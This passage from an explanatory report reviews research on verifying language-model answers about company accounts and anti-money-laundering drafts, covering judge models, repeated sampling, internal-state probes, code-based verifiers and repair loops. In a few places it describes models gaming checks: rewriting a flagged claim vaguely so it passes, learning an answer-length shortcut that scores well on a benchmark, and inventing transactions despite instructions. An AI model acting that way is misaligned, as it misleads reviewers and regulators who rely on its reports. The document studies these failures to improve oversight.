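The software that read the replies may also have added false alarms for two of the nine models. It could not find a properly formatted verdict in 73 of MiniMax's 108 replies and 64 of DeepSeek R1's, so it inferred the verdict from keywords. A long reply that discusses possible errors and then dismisses them could easily be counted as reporting an error.

#### Decimals that gave errors away

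Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score depended partly on how the errors were made. Changing $532 million by 0.5% gives $534.66 million, which stands out in a statement where all other figures are whole millions. In some of its explanations, the model mentioned the odd decimals. When Panda rounded the altered figures like the rest, the model's recall fell from 100% to 79% (49 of the 62 errors), though it still flagged no error-free set.

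That 79% is the study's best estimate of how well a model can check realistic accounts, but it may be slightly too low. Raising inventory by 0.5% creates no visible contradiction if the list of current assets is incomplete. Panda removed errors in figures that the accounts did not display, but apparently not errors in displayed figures that nothing else depends on, so some of the 13 errors that Claude missed may have been impossible to find.

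The test with rounded figures included only two other models. Qwen 3's recall fell from 93.5% to 83.9%, while Llama 4 Maverick's recall and both models' false positive rates stayed the same.

The clean sample is also small, at 43 sets. A model that raised no false alarms on them could still have a false positive rate as high as 8.2% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The study is therefore good evidence that a model can fail badly as a checker under an ordinary-looking prompt, but much weaker evidence that any particular model is safe to rely on.

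#### Errors that were there already

A test of false alarms depends on the clean documents being free of errors, but *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (Lovering, Ebner and colleagues, 2026) shows that real documents can contain errors nobody has noticed. Experts inserted inconsistencies into long technical documents, and GPT-5, the best model in the test, found 64% of them. GPT-5 also made 196 suggestions about 50 research papers, and the researchers judged 136 of these to be real inconsistencies that the papers' authors had missed. A test that treated those papers as clean would have counted all 196 as false alarms. This problem matters less for FinVerBench, because Panda checked that the main identities hold in the clean accounts.

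A checker that misses a third of the errors can still be useful for a first pass. According to Kensho's *Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?*, experts interviewed for the same research estimated that reviewing just the tables in one annual report takes about four hours. But a reviewer should check the model's explanation of any error it finds. In *AuditBench*, which adds errors to financial statements and transaction records, models had trouble explaining the errors they detected, citing the relevant accounting standards, correcting the statements and carrying out a complete audit.

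### Judging an answer against its source

Users more often need to check an answer against accounts that they trust. They can give the question, the accounts and the answer to a second model, usually called a judge, and ask it to accept or reject the answer.

Hall and colleagues compared VeriFin with such a judge. Of Qwen3-30B's answers to the XBRLFiling questions, the judge accepted 166 correct ones and 87 wrong ones, so about a third of the answers it accepted were wrong. VeriFin accepted 304 correct answers from the same set and no wrong ones, so the judge also missed at least 138 correct answers.

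*FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) reports similar problems when a model judges answers from financial agents, which are models that look up filings with software tools before answering. Of all the agents' answers, 46.8% were correct. Of those the judge accepted, 56.4% were correct, a small gain given that it requires running a second model. On the XBRLFiling questions, only 58% of the judge's verdicts were right, and Guan and colleagues report that it tended to reject correct answers.

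A judge has to find the right cell and period in the same table, so it can make the same mistake as the model it is checking. The types of error in the agents' answers also make judging difficult. Guan and colleagues used a language model to sort 190 wrong answers by cause. It attributed 145 to missing, wrong or unsupported evidence and only two to faulty arithmetic or signs, though no person checked this classification. In one case, an agent was asked about Walmart's business outside the United States and used a table of total income before tax instead of income from continuing operations. It reported a fall of 8.9% instead of a rise of 65.6%, and a judge that only repeats the division will accept this answer.

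A language model judges text better when it has something reliable to compare it with. *All That Glisters Is Not Gold* (2026) tested models on financial text altered to be misleading. The models did much better when they could compare the altered text with the original than when they saw only the altered text.

Extra material can also mislead a judge. *FinReflectKG -- HalluBench* (Kumar, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compared six ways of detecting hallucinations on 755 labelled answers about annual reports. The systems that produced the answers used a knowledge graph, a database of facts extracted from the reports. Most of the detectors did much worse when irrelevant facts from the graph were added to the material, and the judges tended to follow the graph over the text of the report. A judge may therefore reject a correct answer if it is given a wrongly extracted figure as a fact.

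#### PHANTOM and long filings

An annual report can run to hundreds of pages, and a language model checking an answer against it may have to find one sentence. For *PHANTOM*, Ji, Seyler and colleagues (2025) built a test of this task from filings with the American securities regulator. They took passages of about 500 tokens and had a language model write a question, a correct answer and a hallucinated answer for each. People checked a portion of these. They then surrounded each passage with other text from real filings, up to 30,000 tokens in total, and placed it at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. They conclude that models without special training have severe difficulty with long documents, and that fine-tuning open models on PHANTOM is a promising remedy.

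The paper's abstract gives no scores, but Thrift (2026) reports some in *PHANTOM (NeurIPS 2025)*, a post on an accounting software blog. According to the post, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking had the best F1 score, 0.882, and models with 7 billion parameters performed close to guessing. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are right, and has a maximum of 1.

*Beyond Binary Detection* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) found that PHANTOM's hallucinated answers tend to be much longer than its correct ones, which makes such scores hard to interpret. Across 15,443 pairs of answers, the hallucinated ones averaged 76.5 words and the correct ones 35. Every hallucinated answer had at least 28 words, while at least half of the correct answers had 25 or fewer. Flagging every answer of 28 words or more, without reading the filing, would therefore catch all the hallucinations and wrongly flag at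 most half of the correct answers. This would give an F1 of at least 0.80 on these pairs.

Models that were not trained on PHANTOM's answers could not have learned this rule from them, so the flaw did not necessarily affect their scores. But a model fine-tuned on PHANTOM could learn the rule and do well on the test without learning to check filings. Anyone who trains a detector should first match the lengths of correct and wrong answers.

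#### Which errors a judge misses

PHANTOM's hallucinations are mostly of one broad type, so Chen and colleagues generated new ones in nine categories and had a model confirm that each was a real hallucination. They ran a language-model detector on the new set. The detector missed 6.8% of wrong numbers, 11.1% of wrong dates and periods, and 38.2% of reasoning errors. The 11.1% is uncertain because another table in the paper implies that the detector missed no wrong dates or periods. In several categories, the detector caught small edits better than long answers that had little in common with the correct one. Document length made no difference.

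These results are encouraging for finding wrong amounts, but the errors were artificial. A program swapped one number in an otherwise correct answer, whereas a model that misreads a table can go on to write an explanation consistent with the wrong figure.

Accuracy is a poor measure of the detector's performance because 3,654 of the roughly 4,085 answers were hallucinations. The detector's accuracy was 80.2%, but flagging every answer would have scored 89.4%. The published figures imply that the detector caught about 78% of the hallucinations and wrongly flagged only about 3% of the other answers, which is far more useful than flagging everything.

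Chen and colleagues improved the accuracy to 95.6% with a new prompt that asks first whether the answer is a hallucination and then what type it is. However, this prompt also gives the detector the correct answer for comparison. Nobody has the correct answer when checking a new answer, so the 95.6% doesn't indicate how well the detector would perform in use.

### Asking the same question again

A simple way to look for errors is to ask the model the same question several times and distrust the answer if the replies differ. This needs no second model and no answer key.

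Agreement among repeated replies shows only how likely the model is to give that answer. A model chooses each token at random, with more probable tokens coming up more often. Suppose a question asks for revenue in 2025, and something about the table's layout gives the model a 95% probability of taking the 2024 figure instead. The chance that eight separate replies all give that wrong figure is 0.95^8, or 66%. If the probability were only 60%, the chance would be less than 2%. Repeating a question is therefore more likely to reveal an error when the replies vary than when the same cause leads nearly all of them to the same wrong figure.

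*Confidently Wrong*, from July 2026, tested three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on about 6,100 calculation questions from FinQA and compared each answer with eight further replies. When all eight agreed with the answer, it was still wrong 23% of the time for Qwen3-8B and 15% for Llama 3.1 8B, with Gemma 2 9B in between.

In 27% to 38% of the unanimous wrong answers, depending on the model, the written reasoning lacked at least one value needed for the calculation, for example because the model had read the wrong item or year. A larger share, 38% to 53%, had the right values but the wrong calculation. The study cannot show how often models agree on the wrong scale, because its scoring program accepted answers that were off by a factor of 100 or 1,000. This rule was meant to avoid penalising a model for writing 25% instead of 0.25, but it also let through some answers in thousands where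 the correct answer was in millions.

#### Twenty answers to each question

When a model gives the same answer every time, that answer is less likely to be wrong if the model is more capable. In September 2026, *What the Window Does Not Contain* (Alam, 2026) tested 12 versions of 11 models by asking each question about venture-financing documents 20 times. Ten were large or commercial models, such as GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and two were versions of a model with 1 billion parameters. In 91.3% of cases, a model gave the same answer all 20 times, and in 86.0% it gave the correct answer all 20 times. So in 5.3% of cases, or about one in 17 of those with unanimous answers, the model gave the same wrong answer every time.

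A model's answers do not reliably vary when evidence is missing, either. For 17 questions, the excerpt given to the models lacked the necessary evidence. The answers to these questions varied in 34% of cases, compared with 9% for questions without such defects. In the remaining cases, about two-thirds, the models gave the same answer all 20 times. Consistent answers therefore do not show that the table covers the question, though varying answers are a reasonable prompt to check.

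For ten of these questions, Alam also replaced the excerpt with one of the same length that contained the evidence. The share of varying answers fell from 27% to 21%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Missing evidence and unstable answers are therefore correlated, but it is unclear whether one causes the other.

#### Asking a different model

Asking several models removes errors peculiar to one of them, but the models can still make the same error for a common reason, such as an ambiguous question. On seven questions, at least 11 of Alam's 12 model versions agreed on an answer that contradicted the answer key. After rereading the documents, Alam decided that both answers were defensible and removed the questions. One document contained share prices from two different issues, and the question didn't specify which. A question about revenue would be ambiguous in the same way if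 the table had both original and restated figures.

Models also tend to give unstable answers to the same questions. Alam compared the least stable questions for each pair of the ten larger models and found 84 overlaps, when about nine would be expected by chance. These answers were unstable rather than necessarily wrong, but the overlap suggests that two models may not be independent checks on an answer.

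A better way to repeat a question is to change the table's layout each time, so that a reading error caused by one layout can show up as a disagreement between the replies. None of these studies tested this method.

### Reading the model's internal states

*Confidently Wrong* also looked for signs of error inside the model. As a model writes, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it updates from layer to layer. The study took the lists from two-thirds of the way through the layers and averaged them over the whole answer. It then fitted a simple statistical formula, called a probe, that estimates from this average whether the answer is correct. Fitting the probe required thousands of answers that a program had already marked right or wrong.

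For comparison, the study used two signals visible from outside the model: the probability the model gave to the tokens it wrote, and self-assessment, in which the model is given its answer again and asked to judge it true or false.

The results below are for unanimous answers to FinQA questions, where agreement can't separate wrong answers from correct ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

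| Model | Probe | Best outside signal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.76 | 0.62 |

The probe was clearly better for all three models. However, 0.5 is too low a baseline for it, because in a smaller test, a probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights still scored about 0.63 by picking up superficial features of the text. Compared with that score, the advantage of the probes is real but modest.

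The probe's lead was largest for wrong calculations and wrong signs, and smaller for values from the wrong item or year. This is unfortunate for checking tables, because code can easily catch a wrong sign or sum once the cells are known, but can't easily catch a wrong cell.

A probe can also flag a question before the model has answered it. A probe that read only the internal states at the end of the question scored 0.70 to 0.73 on the same unanimous answers. This suggests that the probe partly detects difficult questions, not only mistakes in a particular answer.

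A probe could rank answers so that people check the ones most likely to be wrong first. Checking the top 20% of Qwen3-8B's answers in this ranking would find 45% of its errors and miss the other 55%. Checking the same number of answers would find 37% of the errors if the answers were ranked by self-assessment, and 20% if they were picked at random.

Probes do not transfer well between datasets. One trained on FinQA and used on TAT-QA, another set of questions about annual reports, lost 0.07 to 0.16 points and usually did worse than the outside signals. A bank would therefore have to grade many answers to its own questions to train a useful probe, and probably do so again for each new model. The study tested only small models with extended reasoning switched off, so the results may not apply to the larger models that most people use.

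#### What access each method needs

The choice between these methods often depends on the user's access to the model. Companies that sell access over the internet usually don't reveal the model's internal states, so users can't apply a probe.

| Method | Access needed | Extra work per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | The source, and any capable model | One more call |
| Repeated answers | Ordinary access to the answering model | Eight more answers in *Confidently Wrong* |
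| Token probabilities | A service that returns them | Almost none |
| Self-assessment | A service that returns the probabilities of "true" and "false" | One more call |
| Probe | The model's internal states, and graded answers to similar questions | Almost none |

Of these methods, only a judge can consult a source that the answering model did not have, such as the original filing. The other four measure something about the answering model itself, so they can indicate that an answer is doubtful but cannot show that it is wrong.

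### Leaving the verdict to code

A language model is more dependable when it does part of a check than when it makes the final decision. Guan and colleagues built a checker on this principle. For each number in an answer, a model fills in a record with a quotation from the source and the number's period, unit, scale and company. Code discards any quotation that does not appear in the source or does not contain the number. Fixed rules then decide whether the periods and units match, whether the calculation is right and whether the formula fits the question. If the evidence is missing, the checker abstains.

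Of the financial agents' answers that this checker accepted, 76.7% were correct, compared with 56.4% of those the judge accepted. The checker gave a verdict on 81.2% of the answers. On XBRLFiling, where it could look up the figures that companies had filed, it accepted one wrong answer in 596 verdicts. Its advantage over the judge was smaller on FinQA and TAT-QA, where it had only a passage and a table. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from having a separate, reliable source of figures.

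The check can still give a false result if the model assigns the wrong period or unit to a genuine quotation. Guan and colleagues noted this risk but did not measure how often it happens.

#### A test with Claude Sonnet 5.5

Published tests lag behind model releases, and few cover the newest models as checkers. In *FormaFin* (2026), a paper from November, a recent model is the one being checked. The questions concern covenants, which are conditions in a loan agreement, such as a limit on the borrower's debt. A small model with 7 billion parameters translates each covenant into a formula, and software uses the formula to test other models' answers.

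Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered 97.0% of the questions correctly. The formulas caught 95.6% of its errors and wrongly flagged 5.7% of its correct answers. Most flags were false because errors were so rare. In 1,000 answers, the check would catch 29 of about 30 errors and wrongly flag 55 of about 970 correct answers, so only about a third of the flagged answers would be wrong. The more accurate the answering model is, the lower a checker's false positive rate has to be for its flags to be useful.

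*FormaFin* also reports a way to reduce the false alarms. Two models separately translated each condition into a formula, and software found the two formulas equivalent for 92% of the conditions. For questions about those conditions, the check wrongly flagged at most 0.8% of correct answers and still caught at least 94.4% of the errors. Agreement between formulas is more informative than agreement between repeated answers, because equivalent formulas give the same result for every possible set of figures. Two models can still misread a condition in the same way, so a person should confirm each formula before a bank uses it repeatedly.

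## Repairing, withholding or releasing an answer

When a check flags a claim, the system can have the model correct it, delete it, abstain on that point, or ask a person to decide. The best choice depends mostly on why the claim was flagged. If the records contradict the claim, they usually also supply the right value. If they don't show whether the claim is right, asking the model to try again will only produce another guess.

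### Matching the response to the failure

| Reason for the failure | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The records give a different value | Deposits of $39,800 instead of $38,900 | Return the conflict to the model and regenerate |
| The claim is wrong and nobody needs it | A wrong remark about the busiest day of the week | Delete the claim |
| The records cannot settle the claim | The order of D3 and W1 in an export without clock times | Abstain and state what is missing |
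| The answer depends on a choice that no rule covers, or repair has failed | Original or restated revenue | Send it to a person |

Feedback to the model should name the claim and the records it conflicts with, for example "The draft gives total cash deposits of $39,800, but D1 to D4 add up to $38,900". A message that only reports an error doesn't identify which claim to change.

A program could also insert the right total itself, which is safer for an isolated figure. But some corrections affect the rest of the text. An analyst who believes the faulty bank summary's claim about the threshold will check whether the bank filed four currency transaction reports. An analyst who reads the corrected claim should ask instead whether the customer was trying to avoid those reports. A repaired summary might read:

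> Between 2 and 9 March the customer made four cash deposits totalling $38,900, each below the $10,000 threshold for currency transaction reports. A wire of $18,000 left after the third deposit, and another of $20,500 left 45 minutes after the fourth.

The program should run every check again on the new version, because a model can make a correct claim wrong while fixing another. The model can also remove a conflict by making the claim vague. For example, "several cash deposits" passes a check on the number of deposits because it no longer gives a number. To prevent this, the program can require certain facts in every summary, such as the number and total amount of the deposits.

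A repair loop can make a correct answer wrong when the checker is wrong. If the checker's copy of the table lacked D4, it would return a total of $29,000, and the model might well replace a correct $38,900 with it. Automatic repair therefore suits conflicts that code has found in specific rows. When the only sign of an error is another language model's judgment, a person should check the answer first, since such models often reject correct answers.

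Deleting a claim is suitable only when the claim is incidental. Deleting the sentence about the threshold would remove an error from the bank summary, but also the main reason for suspicion.

A system can withhold only the unsupported part of an answer, whereas VeriFin withholds the whole answer. A summary can keep its supported claims and add that the export has no clock times, so the order of the two payments on 5 March is unknown. In anti-money-laundering work, someone then has to obtain the missing times. A bank has 30 days from first detecting suspicious activity to file a report, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025, *Co-Investigator AI*).

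### A repair loop for money-laundering alerts

In April 2026, Torres and colleagues described a system for money-laundering alerts that includes a repair loop. Its design requirements include checking numbers and times and not inventing figures. Software first collects the evidence for an alert and gives each item an identifier. The model then recommends dismissing the alert, monitoring the customer or escalating the case, and writes a rationale. Every paragraph of the rationale must cite at least one identifier, and the model must list supporting evidence separately from contradicting or missing evidence.

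The verifier compares the draft's figures and times with the evidence and checks whether the cited identifiers exist. If a check fails, the verifier returns a specific message, such as "your total amount conflicts with evidence e_T3", and the model rewrites the draft.

The full system adds counterfactual checks, which change a fact the model presented as important, or remove a piece of evidence, and test whether the recommendation and rationale change accordingly. For example, if the model escalates an alert because of repeated deposits just under the limit, it should no longer give those deposits as a reason once the check removes them.

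The researchers compared three versions of the system.

| Version | Numerical inconsistency | Policy hallucination | Citations that exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| With retrieved evidence | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| With retrieved evidence and counterfactual checks | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

#### What the verifier contributed

Torres and colleagues attribute the last improvement, from 0.06 to 0.03, to the counterfactual checks together with the verification and repair loop. But if the verifier ran on all three versions, as they describe, it cannot explain a difference between two of them. The counterfactual checks may have caused the improvement, or the extra calls to the model may have given it more chances to get the figures right.

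The citation results cast doubt on whether the verifier worked as described. A simple lookup can show whether an identifier exists, so a verifier should catch every invented one. Yet 38% of the citations from the model alone were invalid. Perhaps the verifier did not run on that version, or repair often failed and the system released the drafts anyway, or the researchers measured the drafts before repair. If the verifier did not run on the model-only version, the drop from 0.11 to 0.06 combines the effects of verification and retrieval.

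A proper test would run the same model on the same evidence with and without the verifier. It would also count how many drafts failed the first check and how many still failed after repair, neither of which the paper reports.

The rates are hard to apply elsewhere for other reasons too. "Numerical inconsistency" is a combined rate, so a system could halve it by fixing totals while still getting the order of payments wrong. Torres and colleagues tested a large general-purpose model and a smaller, cheaper one but name neither, and their table does not show which one produced the results.

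The data are synthetic. The main dataset has 20,000 alerts from a statistical model of a real bank's records, and the researchers wrote the policy documents and generated the case notes themselves. This evidence is probably tidier than a real bank's. The researchers planned a test with conflicting and incomplete evidence, which would have shown whether the system abstains when it should, but they report no result for it. They recommend that a bank first run such a system on its own past alerts, without letting it affect decisions.

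Accurate figures also don't make the recommendation right. Only 53% of the alerts that the full system escalated were suspicious.

#### When repair keeps failing

To control cost and delay, Torres and colleagues suggest allowing only a few repairs per alert and using the full system only for the riskiest or least certain alerts. They do not specify what happens to a draft that still fails after the last allowed repair. It should go to a person, with the failed claims marked, because releasing the latest version by default would defeat the purpose of the check. There is little reason to skip the checks on amounts and dates for less risky alerts, since those checks run in ordinary code and need very little computation, unlike repeated calls to a model.

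### Guards in other drafting systems

Other systems for drafting suspicious activity reports and explaining alerts use different safeguards for their text, and the researchers tended to measure less than the designs were meant to achieve.

#### Comparing the draft with the case data

Naik and colleagues first gave raw case data to models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. The models' drafts were acceptable for simple cases. In complex cases, the models invented transactions despite instructions not to add information, and correcting the drafts used up the time the models had saved. The researchers' own system, Co-Investigator AI, therefore includes a validation agent that compares amounts, date ranges and identities with the original data and refers mismatches to an investigator.

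This is a sensible design, but the paper reports no error rate with or without the agent. Six investigators rated the drafts on a scale from 1 to 5. Completeness averaged 3.52, which the paper divides by 5 to get 70%. It converts the efficiency rating of 3.06 to 61% in the same way and presents this as a time saving of around 61%, although nobody timed the work. Under this conversion, even the lowest possible rating would count as a 20% saving. The efficiency rating is barely above the middle of the scale.

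#### Relying on instructions

The Singaporean bank OCBC relies on instructions in the prompt and periodic human review. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the bank's system for finding money mules, people whose accounts receive and pass on stolen money. A conventional machine-learning model scores each customer, and the SHAP method estimates how much each piece of data contributed to the score. A language model then gives an analyst an explanation of the ten largest contributions, under instructions to cite nothing else.

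Evaluators rated explanations of 20 confirmed mule cases for factual accuracy on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 4.20, Qwen3-Next-80B 3.65 and Gemma 3 27B 2.55. Exaggerated contributions, some ten times too large, were among the most common errors. The bank responded with stricter instructions and periodic review, but the researchers accept that misleading explanations can still get through. Code would guard better against tenfold errors, since it only has to compare each figure with a list of ten items.

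OCBC also reports that 89% of the alerts its analysts reviewed were real mule cases, up from 61% under its old rules. This result measures the scoring model, not the explanations. The other 11% of alerts concerned customers who were not mules, and the evaluation of the explanations included no such customers.

#### Suppressing unsupported claims

*SCAFDS* (Uddin, 2026) describes what should be a stricter design. It suppresses any statement about a transaction, another bank or a pattern over time unless a related output of the fraud detector exceeds a set threshold. Uddin reports that 60% of the statements are traceable to such an output, but the figure should be 100% if suppression worked as described.

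The 60% is the average of 30%, 50% and 100% for the three types of statement, and does not measure the text. The 30% results from a threshold set to accept the top 30% of values, and Uddin acknowledges that another threshold makes the 100% almost certain. Other results are more informative. Only 57.7% of the values in the reports, such as amounts and dates, matched the synthetic data, and only 58.7% of the reports contained all five required fields. The effect of the constraint is unknown because Uddin did not test a version without it.

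Even with better thresholds, this design would also need to compare the draft with the transaction itself. A detector's output can show that an amount made a transaction look suspicious, but not whether the draft states that amount correctly.

#### A template that claimed too much

Fixed templates can produce unsupported claims too. Abolfadl's *KONTOGRAPH* system drafts text for suspicious activity reports from two kinds of explanation. One lists the payments without which the alert's score would fall below the threshold, while the other gives only an aggregate indicator, such as a total over a period. The software used the same template for both, so when an explanation listed no payments, it wrote "The alert rests on 0 related payment(s)".

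The zero was correct, so a check on the number alone would have passed the sentence. The sentence was wrong because it presented payments as evidence when there were none. Abolfadl gave each kind of explanation its own wording, and the text about indicators now states that it does not refer to any identified transaction. A release check could also require at least one record for every claim that payments support an alert.

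### How many faulty reports get through

A long report can easily contain an error even if each figure is very likely to be right. Suppose a report has 20 figures, each with a 99% chance of being right, and errors are independent. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.99^20 ≈ 0.82, so about 18% of such reports contain at least one error. For 95% of reports to be free of errors, each figure would need about a 99.74% chance of being right.

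If errors share a cause, the same number of errors affects fewer reports. In the extreme case, where the 20 figures in a report are either all right or all wrong, only 1% of reports contain errors.

Torres and colleagues do not specify whether their numerical error rate of 0.03 is a share of drafts or of claims. If it is a share of claims, and a draft makes 20 independent claims, about 46% of drafts have at least one numerical error (1 − 0.97^20), rather than 3%.

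A checker reduces the number of faulty drafts that people receive, but it also flags some correct ones. Suppose 60 of 1,000 drafts are faulty. The checker has a recall of 79%, which Claude Sonnet 4 achieved on realistic errors in company accounts, and an assumed false positive rate of 5%.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty drafts | 47 | 13 | 60 |
| Sound drafts | 47 | 893 | 940 |
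| Total | 94 | 906 | 1,000 |

The share of faulty drafts falls from 6% before the check to 1.4% among those that pass. Half of the 94 flagged drafts are sound, so an automatic repair loop would make the model rewrite 47 drafts unnecessarily. A person who reviews all 94 can release those 47 unchanged.

The 13 faulty drafts that pass are a greater concern, because only someone who reads passed drafts can find them. If reviewers read a random 100 of the 906, there is a 22% chance that the sample contains none of the 13. They would have to read about 185 to reduce this chance to 5%, and if they found one faulty draft, they still wouldn't know which others were faulty. Periodic sampling therefore helps monitor the system but doesn't protect each report. A person should check any report that goes to the authorities against the records before the bank files it, even if it has passed every automatic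 check.

### What to show the reviewer

Showing the evidence beside each claim is more useful than only marking the finished draft "passed", which leaves a reviewer to trust the check or repeat it. For one claim in the example, the display could contain the following:

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Original claim | $38,500 was wired out within 24 hours of the last deposit |
| Records | D4, W1 and W2, with links to the original rows |
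| Test | Add the wires no more than 24 hours from D4 |
| Result | $20,500, from W2 only |
| Verdict | Contradicted |
| Repaired claim | A wire of $20,500 left 45 minutes after the last deposit |

The reviewer's screen should list unresolved claims first, with the information that would settle them. It should also mark statements that no check covered, such as "This activity is unusual for the customer", which contains no amount or date and so can pass every test described here without any support. The same screen should show evidence against the recommendation, as in the format that Torres and colleagues require. For a threshold, the reviewer needs to see the rule and the dates when it applied, because a correct comparison with an outdated limit otherwise looks just like a valid one.

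### Supervisory guidance and the record to keep

American guidance on these systems changed twice in 2026. In April, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and two other federal regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on financial models. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdraws a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. Papers can be out of date on this point. Uddin, for example, wrote after the change but still presents SCAFDS as supporting compliance with the 2011 guidance.

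The April guidance excludes generative AI, and its definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic and most fixed rules. The guidance therefore does not cover the language model that drafts a bank summary or the code that adds up the deposits, though it may cover a statistical model that raised the alert.

The current document for generative systems is OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for bank examiners issued on 4 November. ("Super intelligence" is the federal government's new term for AI.) Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, however advanced the technology is. For example, OCC (2026) suggests that a simple program with authority to start payments could pose a greater risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. A draft suspicious activity report is internal until the bank files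 it, so by this reasoning the approval before filing is the most important control.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm summary, lists practices that a bank may adopt. The bank may document what a system is for and when a person must review its output. It may monitor rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance, which matters here because a system with a low average error rate can still produce a few very damaging reports. The framework also distinguishes a person who approves each output before use from one who watches the system and can intervene. Only the first would see every suspicious activity report before it is filed.

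Neither OCC document sets enforceable requirements, but a bank's existing legal duties still apply. State-supervised banks may face other questions. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

The record of each answer should allow someone to repeat the check later. It should contain

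- the table rows, policies and limits as the model received them
- the prompt and the versions of the model and the checking code
- every draft, including those that failed, and the messages sent back to the model
- the rows, calculation and verdict for each claim
- the reviewer's changes, decision and reasons

*KONTOGRAPH*'s log is a good example of how to store such a record. At the time of each decision, it saves the model version, the code version and the explanation shown. Each entry depends mathematically on the one before, so the system can detect a later alteration and find the first entry affected.

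Exact versions matter because small technical changes can alter results. When Abolfadl converted the fraud detector to another file format, its scores changed by less than one ten-millionth on average. But the number of alerts in the test rose from 6,458 to 7,232, because many scores were very close to the threshold.

Banks must keep the documents that support a suspicious activity report for at least five years, according to Naik and colleagues. The bank should settle with its lawyers whether this includes a model's failed drafts before anyone sets up automatic deletion. It also needs to restrict access to the record, since it must not let customers learn that it has reported them.
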